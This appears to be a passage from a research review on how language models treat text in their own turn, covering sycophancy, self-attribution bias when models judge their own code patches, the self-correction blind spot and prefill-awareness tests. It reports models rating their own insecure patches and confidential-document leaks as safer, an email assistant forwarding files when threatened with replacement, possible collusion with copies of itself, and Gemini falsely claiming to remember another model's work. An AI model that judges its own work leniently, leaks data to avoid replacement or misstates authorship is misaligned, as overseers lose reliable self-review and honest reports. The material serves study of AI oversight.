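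In one of these runs, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies, which it called "unrelated garbage text". It recognised that the text was out of place but still treated it as its own.

The problem also occurs in GPT-5.2, which is newer than any model Laban and colleagues tested. *Pigeonholing* (2026) adds some evidence on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It compares how often a model solves each of a set of spatial puzzles with and without two wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns. If being good at a puzzle protected a model from the wrong answers, the two success rates would be strongly correlated. The correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 correlation is not distinguishable from zero, so its success on a puzzle without the errors barely predicted its success with them. These correlations do not measure how far accuracy fell, and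 the size of the effect in the latest models is unknown.

### When the user and the assistant disagree

Chat models are known for giving in to users, although a model that relies too much on its own answers might be expected to stick to them when a user disagrees. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that a user's wrong suggestion could lower accuracy by up to 27%.

Pan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, point out that experiments on deference and stubbornness give the model unequal amounts of information from the user and the assistant. Nearly all of it comes from the user in tests of deference, while the history in tests of stubbornness is mostly the assistant's long solutions. Their own test gives the model equal amounts from both.

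The user and the assistant each assign a different value to the same thing. For example, the user might say that the cup is red and the assistant that it is blue, and the model must then give the cup's colour. Other conversations use letters and numbers instead of objects and colours. The user's value comes last in half of the conversations and the assistant's in the other half, because most models favour whichever came later. Nothing in a model's general knowledge favours either answer, so apart from chance, only the speaker's role can lead it to choose one speaker's values more often.

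If $N_U$ is the number of answers that match the user's statement and $N_A$ the number that match the assistant's, the bias is

$$B = \frac{N_U - N_A}{N_U + N_A}$$

It ranges from −1 (always the assistant) to 1 (always the user). Pan and colleagues tested 26 commercial and 26 open-weight models. These values come from the shares of answers they report:

| Model | Letters and numbers | Objects and colours |
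|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | −0.12 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| Grok 3 Mini | −0.02 | −0.27 |
| o1 Preview | −0.43 | 0.13 |

No model strongly favoured the assistant in both tests, and many of the older ones strongly favoured the user. Reasoning models were mostly close to neutral. Pan and colleagues describe GPT-5 as having little or no bias, but this is an average across the two tests. It sided with the user on 85% of the colour questions and slightly favoured the assistant on the number questions. A near-neutral average can therefore include a strong bias on one test, and these tests may not predict how a model behaves on other material.

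Base models showed no consistent bias, so the bias must come from later training. To find out which part, Pan and colleagues trained two small instruct models, one Llama and one Qwen, on different kinds of data. Training on human preferences, where the model learns to produce answers people prefer, increased the bias towards the user. Training on worked solutions to maths and science problems reduced it. The researchers suggest that such solutions teach a model to use its own earlier text as a source. Training on an existing dataset designed to reduce sycophancy made only a small difference.

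The bias is also easy to change on purpose. A few hundred training steps on conversations like those in the test moved it in either direction. Training on colours also changed the results on numbers, and training on colours or numbers changed which side the models took in debates about philosophy.

A model can therefore both overuse its old answers and defer to the user. In Pan and colleagues' test, which has an explicit contradiction about a single fact, many models follow the user. But users never contradict most of what is in a real conversation. In the t-SNE example, GPT-5.2 changed the method as the user asked, but in the same reply it kept the old distance setting, which the user hadn't mentioned. A user's correction usually names only one of the dozens of such details an answer can contain.

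A correction works best if it names everything that should change, but if an early answer went badly wrong, users are safer starting a new conversation with the complete request than continuing to correct the old one. The 14-point gap for GPT-4o is the best evidence for this.

### Repeated choices

Earlier answers can also make a model less repetitive. In *B-score* (ICML 2025), Vo, Kim and colleagues asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9. In separate conversations, the answer was 7 in 70% of cases and 4 in another 25%. When they asked repeatedly within one conversation, with the earlier answers visible, the share of sevens fell to about 10%, the rate expected from a random choice.

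They tested eight models on 36 questions and measured the difference for each answer $a$:

$$B(a) = P_{\text{separate}}(a) - P_{\text{same}}(a)$$

For the digit 7, this is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. A value near zero means that the model gives the answer equally often in both settings, either because it was never biased towards it or because it gives that answer consistently. (This B-score is unrelated to Pan and colleagues' measure.)

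The effect depends on the type of question. For GPT-4o, a visible history reduced bias by 41% on requests for a random choice, 27% on questions about preferences and 15% on difficult questions. On easy questions with one right answer, the change was 6%.

Simple copying can't explain this, because copying would produce more sevens. The model seems to use its earlier answers as evidence of what the next one should be, given the request. When the request is for random digits, a different digit after several sevens makes the series look more random. The bookkeeping task gives the model no comparable reason to depart from its earlier wrong totals, at least if it answers without reasoning.

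Researchers who want to know how often a model gives a certain answer should therefore ask in separate conversations. Answers from one conversation are not independent samples, and for random choices they would make GPT-4o look much less biased than it is when a user asks only once.

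## How models judge text placed in their own turn

Coding agents often review their own work. After an agent writes a patch (a change to a program's code), the harness asks the same model, in the same conversation, whether the patch is correct or safe to run. By then the patch is part of an assistant turn, and models tend to rate it more favourably there than when the same patch is in a user's message.

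In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured models' tendency to judge the same content more favourably when the format presents it as their own, and named it self-attribution bias.

### One action in three places

Khullar and colleagues kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. In the baseline format, the action is in a user message in a new conversation, and the model rates it on a ten-point scale. In the previous-turn format, the action is in an earlier assistant message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in one response. They also varied who actually produced the action and what the prompt said about its author.

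| Task | What the models judged | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | Patches for real software faults from SWE-Bench | The tested models |
| Code risk | Patches with security holes | The tested models |
| Computer use | 200 scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails | A fixed dataset |
| Leaked documents | An email assistant that forwards confidential files when threatened with replacement | The tested models |
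| Questions and dilemmas | Multiple-choice answers, and essays and stories about ethical problems | Mostly fixed text |

For code correctness, the researchers chose faults that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common. They ran each project's own tests to see which patches worked. For code risk, they planted code comments that looked like notes from the project's maintainers and asked for something insecure, then kept only the patches in which the model had complied.

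Khullar and colleagues tested eleven models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 from Anthropic; Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google; and GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-5 and two of gpt-oss from OpenAI. They give the count as ten, and their ranking of ten models leaves out GPT-4o.

### Leniency towards bad work

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well a judge separates working patches from failing ones. Here, AUROC is the probability that the judge rates a random working patch above a random failing one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 with the patch in a user message (the baseline), 0.92 with the patch in a previous assistant turn, and 0.89 with the patch in the same turn as the rating.

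A bias that raised every rating equally would not have done this. Writing $r_+$ for the rating of a working patch and $r_-$ for that of a failing one,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_+ > r_-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(r_+ = r_-)$$

Adding the same number to both ratings changes nothing in the formula. In this invented example, a judge rates three working and three failing patches:

| | Working patches | Failing patches | AUROC |
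|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 7, 8, 9 | 2, 4, 6 | 1.00 |
| Every rating rises by 1 | 8, 9, 10 | 3, 5, 7 | 1.00 |
| Only failing patches rise, by 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 5, 7, 9 | 0.67 |

In the second row, a developer can restore the judge's accuracy by raising the pass mark one point. In the third row, no pass mark works, because one that rejects every failing patch also rejects every working one. GPT-5's ratings looked more like the third row. They rose more for its failing patches than for its working ones, so the judge lost accuracy on the patches it was meant to reject.

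The effect also changed a model's decisions in one code-risk setting, where it was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the format presented the patch as its own. In the leaked-documents task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a disclosure at 9 or 10 when it appeared in a fresh context but at 0 when it appeared in the model's own turn. Differences this large were rare, but equally large ones in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

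Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of its code, and found that more reasoning did not steadily reduce the bias.

### Stated authorship and placement

Telling a model that it wrote a text seems to cause little of the bias. Khullar and colleagues left insecure patches in the user's message and changed only the sentence about who wrote them, which they attributed to the model itself, attributed to another model, or left out. A model's average ratings under these prompts typically stayed within half a point of each other. Ratings of risk fell much further when the patch was in the model's own turn, with no statement of authorship.

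*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear effect of stated authorship in ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models rated sets of 20 story elements that they had chosen from a fixed list of 200, so there was no writing style to recognise. The label "your own selection" raised ratings by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with "another language model", regardless of who had made the selection.

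That is about 7% of the scale, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%, so the two results are closer than they look. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its ratings for selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its ratings for those labelled as another model's. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised overall ratings by only 0.2 points out of 10 and slightly lowered feasibility ratings.

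Placing a patch in the model's own turn changes the surrounding conversation as well as the role label. The baseline format presents the patch in a new conversation, while in the previous-turn format the patch follows a request to write it. Some of the leniency could come from this difference. But a generic effect of the format should appear regardless of who wrote the patch, and in the coding tests it mostly didn't. Khullar and colleagues had the models rate one another's patches too, and the bias was strongest when a model judged its own. Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in both formats.

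A model's extra leniency towards its own patches must come from the text of the patches. Shared misunderstandings can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 ranked its own patches almost perfectly when they were in a user message. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way, though this could affect a model's rating even if it can't say who wrote the patch. *Style, Not Self* (2026) attributes models' guesses about which code is theirs to surface style. If surface style also causes the leniency, reformatting a patch should reduce it, but Khullar and colleagues did not test this.

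Results on other tasks are less consistent. In the computer-use scenarios, models were more lenient towards actions in their own turn even though they had not chosen them. An earlier version of the research, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. For essays the models had not written, the average shift ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B, and seven of the ten models became harsher. Khullar and colleagues nevertheless describe lenient shifts as more common in that test, which is possible only if the harsh shifts were fewer but larger.

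### Judges tested on saved examples

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of examples, often from other models or from people. If the judge will later rate its own actions in its own turn, such a test can make it look better than it is. Suppose a developer plans to ask a coding agent "Is this patch correct?" after each patch it writes, but tests the question on saved patches from another model. The test might give an AUROC of 0.99, as Claude Sonnet 4 got on GPT-5's patches, while the deployed judge performs closer to the 0.92 that GPT-5 got on its own patches. The developer would also set the pass mark too low, because failing patches get higher ratings in use than in the test.

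Saved examples can still reveal the bias if the judge wrote them. In the previous-turn format, Khullar and colleagues recorded a model's patch and put it back as an assistant message, and the bias appeared anyway. They call such text on-policy, but a replayed patch is off-policy under this report's stricter definition. A developer who switches to a new model would have to generate the examples again, because the old ones would be another model's work.

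Copying the action into a user message in a new conversation is safer. This takes more computation, since a follow-up question in the original conversation can reuse results the server has already stored. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias after hundreds of turns, or after a summary has replaced the action, is unknown.

The bias also makes it harder to tell whether a model is deliberately covering for a copy of itself, a concern in AI safety. A model can judge its own actions too leniently without trying to protect a copy, so leniency alone is weak evidence of collusion.

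### Self-preference

A model shows self-preference when it favours its own text over alternatives, for example when choosing the better of two answers to the same question, one of which is its own. It shows self-attribution bias when its rating of a single text changes with the format, so a model can have either bias without the other.

Self-preference is harder to measure because a model's own answers may actually be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how models and outside judges score the models' medical conversations. As the conversations got longer, the share of competing conversations that Claude Opus ranked below its own rose from 51.6% to 88.4%. But Opus scored its own work more harshly than the outside judges did, and the share rose because its conversations had improved.

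Researchers therefore began to count only cases in which the judge's own answer was the worse one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that even in these cases a model may pick its own answer out of uncertainty, because a model that got a question wrong probably can't judge other answers to it well either.

Their correction replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Let $s(x, a, b)$ be the probability that the judge picks answer $a$ over answer $b$ on question $x$. With $o_J$ as the judge's own answer, $o_K$ as the other model's wrong answer and $o_R$ as the better answer, the remaining self-preference is

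$$\Delta(x) = s(x, o_J, o_R) - s(x, o_K, o_R)$$

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B assigned an average probability of 65.4% to its own wrong answers and 42.1% to other models' wrong answers on the same questions, a self-preference of 23.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B assigned 35.5% to its own wrong answers, which was 0.3 points more than it assigned to other models' wrong answers.

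Roytburg and colleagues applied the correction to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier papers' experiments. Only 51% of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant, and uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The remaining 10.4% came disproportionately from larger models and from some tasks, such as MMLU. Chae and colleagues found a similar result when their judges saw no labels. The judges' apparent preference for their own selections disappeared after the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges whose ratings varied too little. At least 81% of those judges' ratings on each criterion fell on two adjacent scores.

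This correction does not undermine the result on self-attribution bias. Khullar and colleagues compared the same judge's ratings of the same patch, so the patch was equally hard to judge in both formats.

### The self-correction blind spot

Even when nobody asks for a rating, models also correct fewer errors in their own turn than in the user's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the assistant's answer, as a prefill. In one example, the planted answer to 1 + 1 was 3. The model replied that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but ended its turn without a correction when the error was in its own.

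Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in own turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in user turn})}$$

It is 0 if placement makes no difference and 1 if the model never recovers from errors in its own turn. The average across 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer:

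| Task | Error in user's message | Error in own answer | Own answer, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models had mostly been able to correct the error. Claude Sonnet 4, the newest closed model in the test, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

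Tsui attributes this to the training data. In ordinary fine-tuning conversations, the assistant almost never corrects itself partway through an answer. The median example in the collections Tsui checked contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the medians in two large collections of reasoning text were 30 and 170. After Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning, its accuracy on school maths problems where its own answer already contained an error rose from 2% to 36%. The experiment comes close to testing the idea that consistent training conversations teach a model to stay consistent with its earlier text.

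The role itself also matters. Tsui averaged the difference in Llama 3.1 8B's activations between errors in the assistant's turn and errors in the user's turn, then steered the model towards the user direction. Accuracy on the same task rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while steering along a random direction of equal length left it at 1.9%. At the strongest setting, the model occasionally wrote an assistant header before its correction, as if its own answer were a user message. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

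The 64.5% doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use, because the planted errors came from elsewhere. The model also has to reply to an error in the user's message, whereas an answer in its own turn that already looks complete may lead it to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role from that of the position in the conversation. When Tsui moved models' real, uncorrected errors into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of those errors.

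Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, but reasoning did not reliably reduce self-attribution bias. This may be because the tasks differ. Reinforcement learning on maths rewards a model for correcting its working, but may never reward it for rating a finished patch accurately.

### Answers and drafts under challenge

A visible earlier answer can also make a model less likely to change its answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, showed it advice from a fictitious second model, and let it answer again. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible in its own turn, and in 32.5% when they replaced that answer with "xx". When the advice opposed its first answer, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%.

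In an easy task about even numbers, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's answer with a wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying what was in its turn.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no clear sign that a reluctance to change its mind makes a model reject good corrections to its own writing. They had four mid-sized models write drafts for instructions that a program can check, such as writing everything in capitals. For each of 85 faulty drafts, they offered one edit that the program had confirmed as a valid fix. The model that wrote the draft accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation, and models from other families judged the same edit in new conversations.

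Authors rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to 2.7, so authors may have been slightly more willing to accept corrections, or there may be no difference. Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. The interval alone would limit any extra reluctance among authors to about 3 points, but the comparison also changed which model was judging. Rejection rates in the new conversations ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts were under review, while authors' rates stayed between 13.7% and 17.5%, so the 13-point limit is safer.

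The result is compatible with self-attribution bias, because a model could overrate its draft and still accept a correction to it. Guey and Bougault showed the model a specific correction to an easily checked fault, while Khullar and colleagues left the model to find the fault itself. The correction also came in a user message, and many models side with the user when the user and assistant turns disagree (the user-assistant bias).

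Moving a review to a new conversation may therefore help less with finding errors than with ratings. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts. The F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a new one. Song excluded one run because its records could not be verified. With that run included, a review in a new session would also have scored significantly better than a single review in the original session.

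## Whether models notice that a turn was supplied

A model can favour its own patches without being able to identify which ones it wrote. Researchers test whether a model can recognise its own writing by putting text into an assistant turn and asking the model whether it wrote that text. In June 2026, Andy Wang, Parv Mahajan, David Demitri Africa and colleagues published a large set of these tests in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. Some Claude models often recognised supplied text when asked. Other models mostly did worse, and hardly any model mentioned the supplied text without being asked.

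Prefill awareness is a model's ability to distinguish supplied or edited assistant text from its own output. Wang and colleagues measure whether the model says that a turn was supplied (detection) and whether it departs from that turn's direction (resistance).

### Harmless choices

Harmful text is a poor way to test whether a model notices that a turn was supplied. A model that refuses to continue a supplied plan to seize power may have noticed that someone else wrote it, or it may refuse to help with such plans whoever wrote them. Wang and colleagues therefore used choices with little at stake, such as tea or coffee. They had GPT-5 write 3,000 questions offering such choices and kept 1,527 after removing near-duplicates.

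They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions on which it made the same choice all seven times. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5. Eight models both accepted prefills and had enough stable answers: three Claude 4.5 models, two versions of Gemini Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3. Each model has its own set of questions, so the models' scores are not strictly comparable.

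The researchers then supplied text that argued for the option the model had not chosen. In one example, Opus 4.5 consistently preferred indie games to blockbuster games.

| Kind of tampering | What the researchers supplied | How the conversation continued |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | An unfinished reasoning block that leans towards blockbusters because of their scale and polish | The reasoning turned to memorable smaller titles, and the answer was indie games |
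| Start of the answer | About 25 words saying that indie games can't match blockbusters, cut off mid-sentence | The answer praised blockbusters further, then said that Opus itself leaned towards indie games |
| Whole past turn | A complete earlier answer in favour of blockbusters, after which the user asks for one final answer | Opus chose indie games |

The first two are prefills as this report uses the term, and the third is a completed supplied turn. Claude models don't accept text inserted into their hidden reasoning, so for them the researchers opened a reasoning block in the visible answer instead.

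In the main experiment, the model under test had written the supplied text itself, in a separate request that told it which option to argue for. The text was therefore off-policy but still in the model's own style. The researchers also supplied text arguing for the model's preferred option, to separate the effect of tampering from the effect of an opinion unusual for the model.

### Detection and resistance

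The researchers measured resistance by having GPT-5 judge whether the model's final position departed from the one in the supplied text. To measure detection, they then asked the model whether any of its earlier content had come from tampering. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning.

A detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms, since a model that always answers "not me" detects everything. Balanced accuracy combines the two:

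$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{not me} \mid \text{supplied}) + P(\text{me} \mid \text{own})\big)$$

A model that detects 35% of supplied texts and never raises a false alarm scores (0.35 + 1.00) / 2 = 67.5%. One that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

Opus 4.5 detected about one-third of the tampered reasoning and had no false alarms, for a score of 67.6%. It detected about the same share of tampered answer openings, but only 9% of tampered past turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of the tampered reasoning and 66% of the tampered openings, with a few false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing.

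Opus 4.5 resisted tampered reasoning in 48.6% of cases, often without flagging the tampering. The table shows how often it resisted or flagged the tampering but did not do both.

| Kind of tampering | Flagged it but followed it | Resisted it without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Whole past turn | 4% | 28% |

Across all models, kinds of tampering and directions, the correlation between balanced accuracy and resistance was only 0.08, so how well a model detects supplied text is almost useless for predicting how often it resists that text.

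But that correlation compares overall rates, and the two can still go together in individual conversations. For tampered reasoning, the figures imply that Opus did both in about 24% of cases, compared with about 17% (0.35 × 0.486) if the two were unrelated. This may be because the detection question comes after the model's reply, so a model that has just contradicted the supplied text can treat the contradiction as evidence of tampering.

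### Style and preference

Wang and colleagues had other models, such as GPT-4o, reword the supplied texts while keeping their arguments, so that they could compare the effect of a foreign style with that of an opposing preference. The table shows odds ratios, the factors by which each change multiplies the odds of detection or resistance. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 4.73 would raise a detection rate of 9% to about 32%.

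| Model | Detection: foreign style | Detection: opposing preference | Resistance: foreign style | Resistance: opposing preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.73 | 1.74 | 1.60 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.73 | 1.77 | 1.13 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.72 | 0.71 | 6.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.99 | 3.72 | 0.61 | 13.5 |

In the Claude models, style mainly affects detection and preference mainly affects resistance. The 1.60 for Opus nearly disappears in the researchers' preferred analysis, which accounts for differences between questions. In Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, style made no difference to the detection rate.

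The large ratios in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem, because the measure almost guarantees a strong effect of preference. A model that ignores the supplied text and gives its usual answer counts as resisting when the text opposes its preference, but as complying when the text supports it. Better evidence is that Opus resisted much more often on questions where more of its seven earlier answers had agreed, while its detection rate hardly changed.

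The gap between the two measures widened on questions about ethics and power-seeking. On 331 candidate questions, again filtered for stable answers, Opus's resistance to tampered reasoning rose to 86.8%, but its balanced accuracy fell to 52.7%, close to chance. Its replies almost never disowned the supplied text. When a supplied turn called it immoral to wake a niece for school, Opus's reply reversed the verdict and described its first response as overthinking. Opus treated the text as its own mistake, much as GPT-5.2 did when it apologised for the unrelated passages in its history.

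Some models that seem unable to detect tampering can detect it when the signal is stronger. Gemma flagged 1% of texts rewritten in capitals with many exclamation marks, but 95.7% of texts rewritten in a babyish internet style full of "uwu". Qwen3-coder flagged only 4.4% of the texts in the babyish style.

### Asking in different ways

Detection also depends on how researchers ask. When they let Opus 4.5 reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on tampered reasoning rose from 72% to 96% (the same short question had given 67.6% in the main experiment). With the strongest prompting, it detected 95% of the tampered reasoning. Better prompts raised its accuracy on past turns from near chance to between 69% and 72%. A question that did not mention tampering lowered its accuracy on all three kinds of tampered text.

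A warning at the start of the conversation had a similar effect, raising detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45 points. But when past turns had not been tampered with, the warning also raised the share of replies in which Opus departed from its own earlier answer from 1% to 12%.

Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort the explanations that Opus gave in 2,322 correct detections. For tampered reasoning, 97% of the explanations mentioned an odd structure, almost always the visible reasoning tag. For the start of an answer, 77% mentioned a style unlike Opus's own, and 57% mentioned experiences or preferences that Opus says it doesn't have, such as a taste for chewy gummies. For past turns, half mentioned a contradiction, usually between the supplied answer and the one Opus gave afterwards.

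A model's stated reason for a verdict may not be the real one. Opus usually cited the reasoning tag, but the published examples of its untampered answers include the same tag. Its balanced accuracy of 96% means it rarely flagged untampered answers, so the tag alone probably didn't decide its verdicts.

### Long transcripts and misleading clues

The same paper tests models in settings closer to real use. In the first, Wang and colleagues gave models 500 synthetic transcripts of AI agents doing something seriously wrong, such as stealing a model's weights or sabotaging research. They cut each transcript before a harmful step near its end, let the model continue, and then asked whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" in 88% of cases.

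That figure has no control, because the researchers could not readily get Opus to produce comparable misconduct of its own. Opus might have denied writing that too. For example, if it disowned 80% of the harmful transcripts it had written, its balanced accuracy would be only (0.88 + 0.20) / 2 = 54%.

Most of the models seldom acknowledged the earlier misconduct unprompted, even when they stopped taking part in it. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the harmful behaviour in about 94% of cases, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Opus 4.5 acknowledged the misconduct most often, in about 48% of its continuations, while most models did so in under 10%.

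Harmless transcripts allow a proper control because a model can produce its own. Six models generated transcripts of programming work, other agent tasks and ordinary chats, and each then judged its own transcripts and those of the others. For Claude models, the researchers left out transcripts by other Claude models, which would have been harder to tell from their own. In each cell, the first number is the balanced accuracy with a short question, and the second is the balanced accuracy with a prompt that explained how prefilling works and what signs to look for.

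| Model | Programming | Other agent tasks | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 50.0 / 73.2 | 52.3 / 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3 / 86.3 | 49.3 / 63.2 | 49.8 / 58.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0 / 67.0 | 66.9 / 57.1 | 51.8 / 54.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 / 58.2 | 73.0 / 77.7 | 74.0 / 72.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9 / 46.2 | 52.6 / 49.7 | 49.5 / 50.0 |

No model did well everywhere. Reasoning was less reliable here than with the simple preferences, and a prompt that invited reasoning lowered Opus 4.5's score on programming from 80.0% to 52.2%. Opus 4.6 disowned almost all the programming transcripts by other models, but it also disowned most of its own successful ones, which a test without its own transcripts as a control would have missed.

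Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed a bug and the tests passed. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about it, Gemini claimed the work and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." It may have based its answer on whether the work was good enough to be its own.

Formatting revealed the source of other transcripts. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations, stored an identifier with each message from GPT-5.2. When the researchers reloaded these transcripts and sent them to another model, Inspect added the identifier to the end of each message as a coded tag. Inspect's transcript viewer did not show the tag, but the model received it in the text.

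Opus 4.5 noticed the tags and sometimes cited them as proof that it had not written the messages. With the tags removed, its attribution rate on chat transcripts fell from 34% to 10%. On programming transcripts the rate rose from 43% to 51%, but with only 47 transcripts in each group, that could be chance. A researcher who looked only at the viewer could easily have mistaken the chat result for self-recognition.

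### One set of conversations for every model

Transcripts that models generate themselves differ in length, tools and success, so Wang and colleagues also built a set of transcripts that was the same for every model. They made 14 versions of each of 198 existing conversations, for a total of 2,772. In most versions, they replaced one assistant turn with text from another source, and in the rest they left it unchanged. Fourteen models then estimated the probability that this turn came from a different source than the other assistant turns.

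Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, at 0.80. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.76, Opus 4.5 scored 0.75 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.66. GPT-4o (0.43) and GPT-4.1 Mini (0.34) did worse than chance, so they tended to rate the original turns as more suspicious than the supplied ones.

The tested models had not written the original turns either, so their task was to find the turn that didn't match its neighbours, using evidence also available to a careful human reader. In one conversation about crime near an address in Virginia, the assistant's messages were short and casual except for a long, formal list that GPT-4o-mini had written. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 85% because of the change in style, and GPT-4o-mini put it at 10%. The scores depended little on which model had written the inserted text.

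Models that were good at detecting a replaced turn were often bad at identifying which sentences were foreign. Opus 4.6 had an F1 score of 0.12 on this, while GPT-4o-mini, one of the worst detectors, scored 0.55. Wang and colleagues conclude that detection and identification are separate abilities. The scoring may explain some of the difference. In their examples the whole turn is foreign, so a model that indiscriminately lists most of the sentences scores well, while one that picks only the oddest sentence scores badly.

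When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversations, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering. One conversation, about a Holocaust denier, contained a supplied turn about LangChain, a software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 100% probability that the turn was foreign when asked directly, but when asked to continue the conversation, it ignored the turn and replied to the rest.

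Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 objected unprompted. In one case, the supplied turn had the assistant boast of identity theft and other fraud, and Opus 4.5 replied that these were "not things I would actually say". *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues, also described the ability to notice supplied turns as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous. The tests in both publications predate the current models, whose scores could be quite different.

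### Edited reasoning

Reasoning models seem to be worse at noticing changes to their real reasoning blocks. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen3 reasoning model on difficult science, maths and general-knowledge questions. They edited half of the reasoning blocks, warned the models that their reasoning might have been edited, and asked them during or after the reasoning whether it had been.

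Accuracy was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was often not significant. On two of the three sets of questions, most results were no better than chance even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. Replacing the entire block with another model's reasoning was similarly hard to detect. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance.

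Napa and colleagues then started with reasoning from a different model and edited half of those blocks. The tested models found these edits about as well as edits to their own reasoning, with no significant difference for any model. This suggests that the models were looking for faults in the reasoning, which they can do whoever wrote it. The test with a complete replacement is more direct evidence about self-recognition, because the models only have to judge whose reasoning it is.

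In another test, Napa and colleagues told the models that one step had been changed and asked which one. The models almost never found a paraphrased or missing step. gpt-oss-120b found an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% of cases, and Qwen in 89.5%. But when the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the previous one, detection fell well below chance.

Napa and colleagues describe an informal 2025 study in which DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b rarely flagged edits to their reasoning. The models were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

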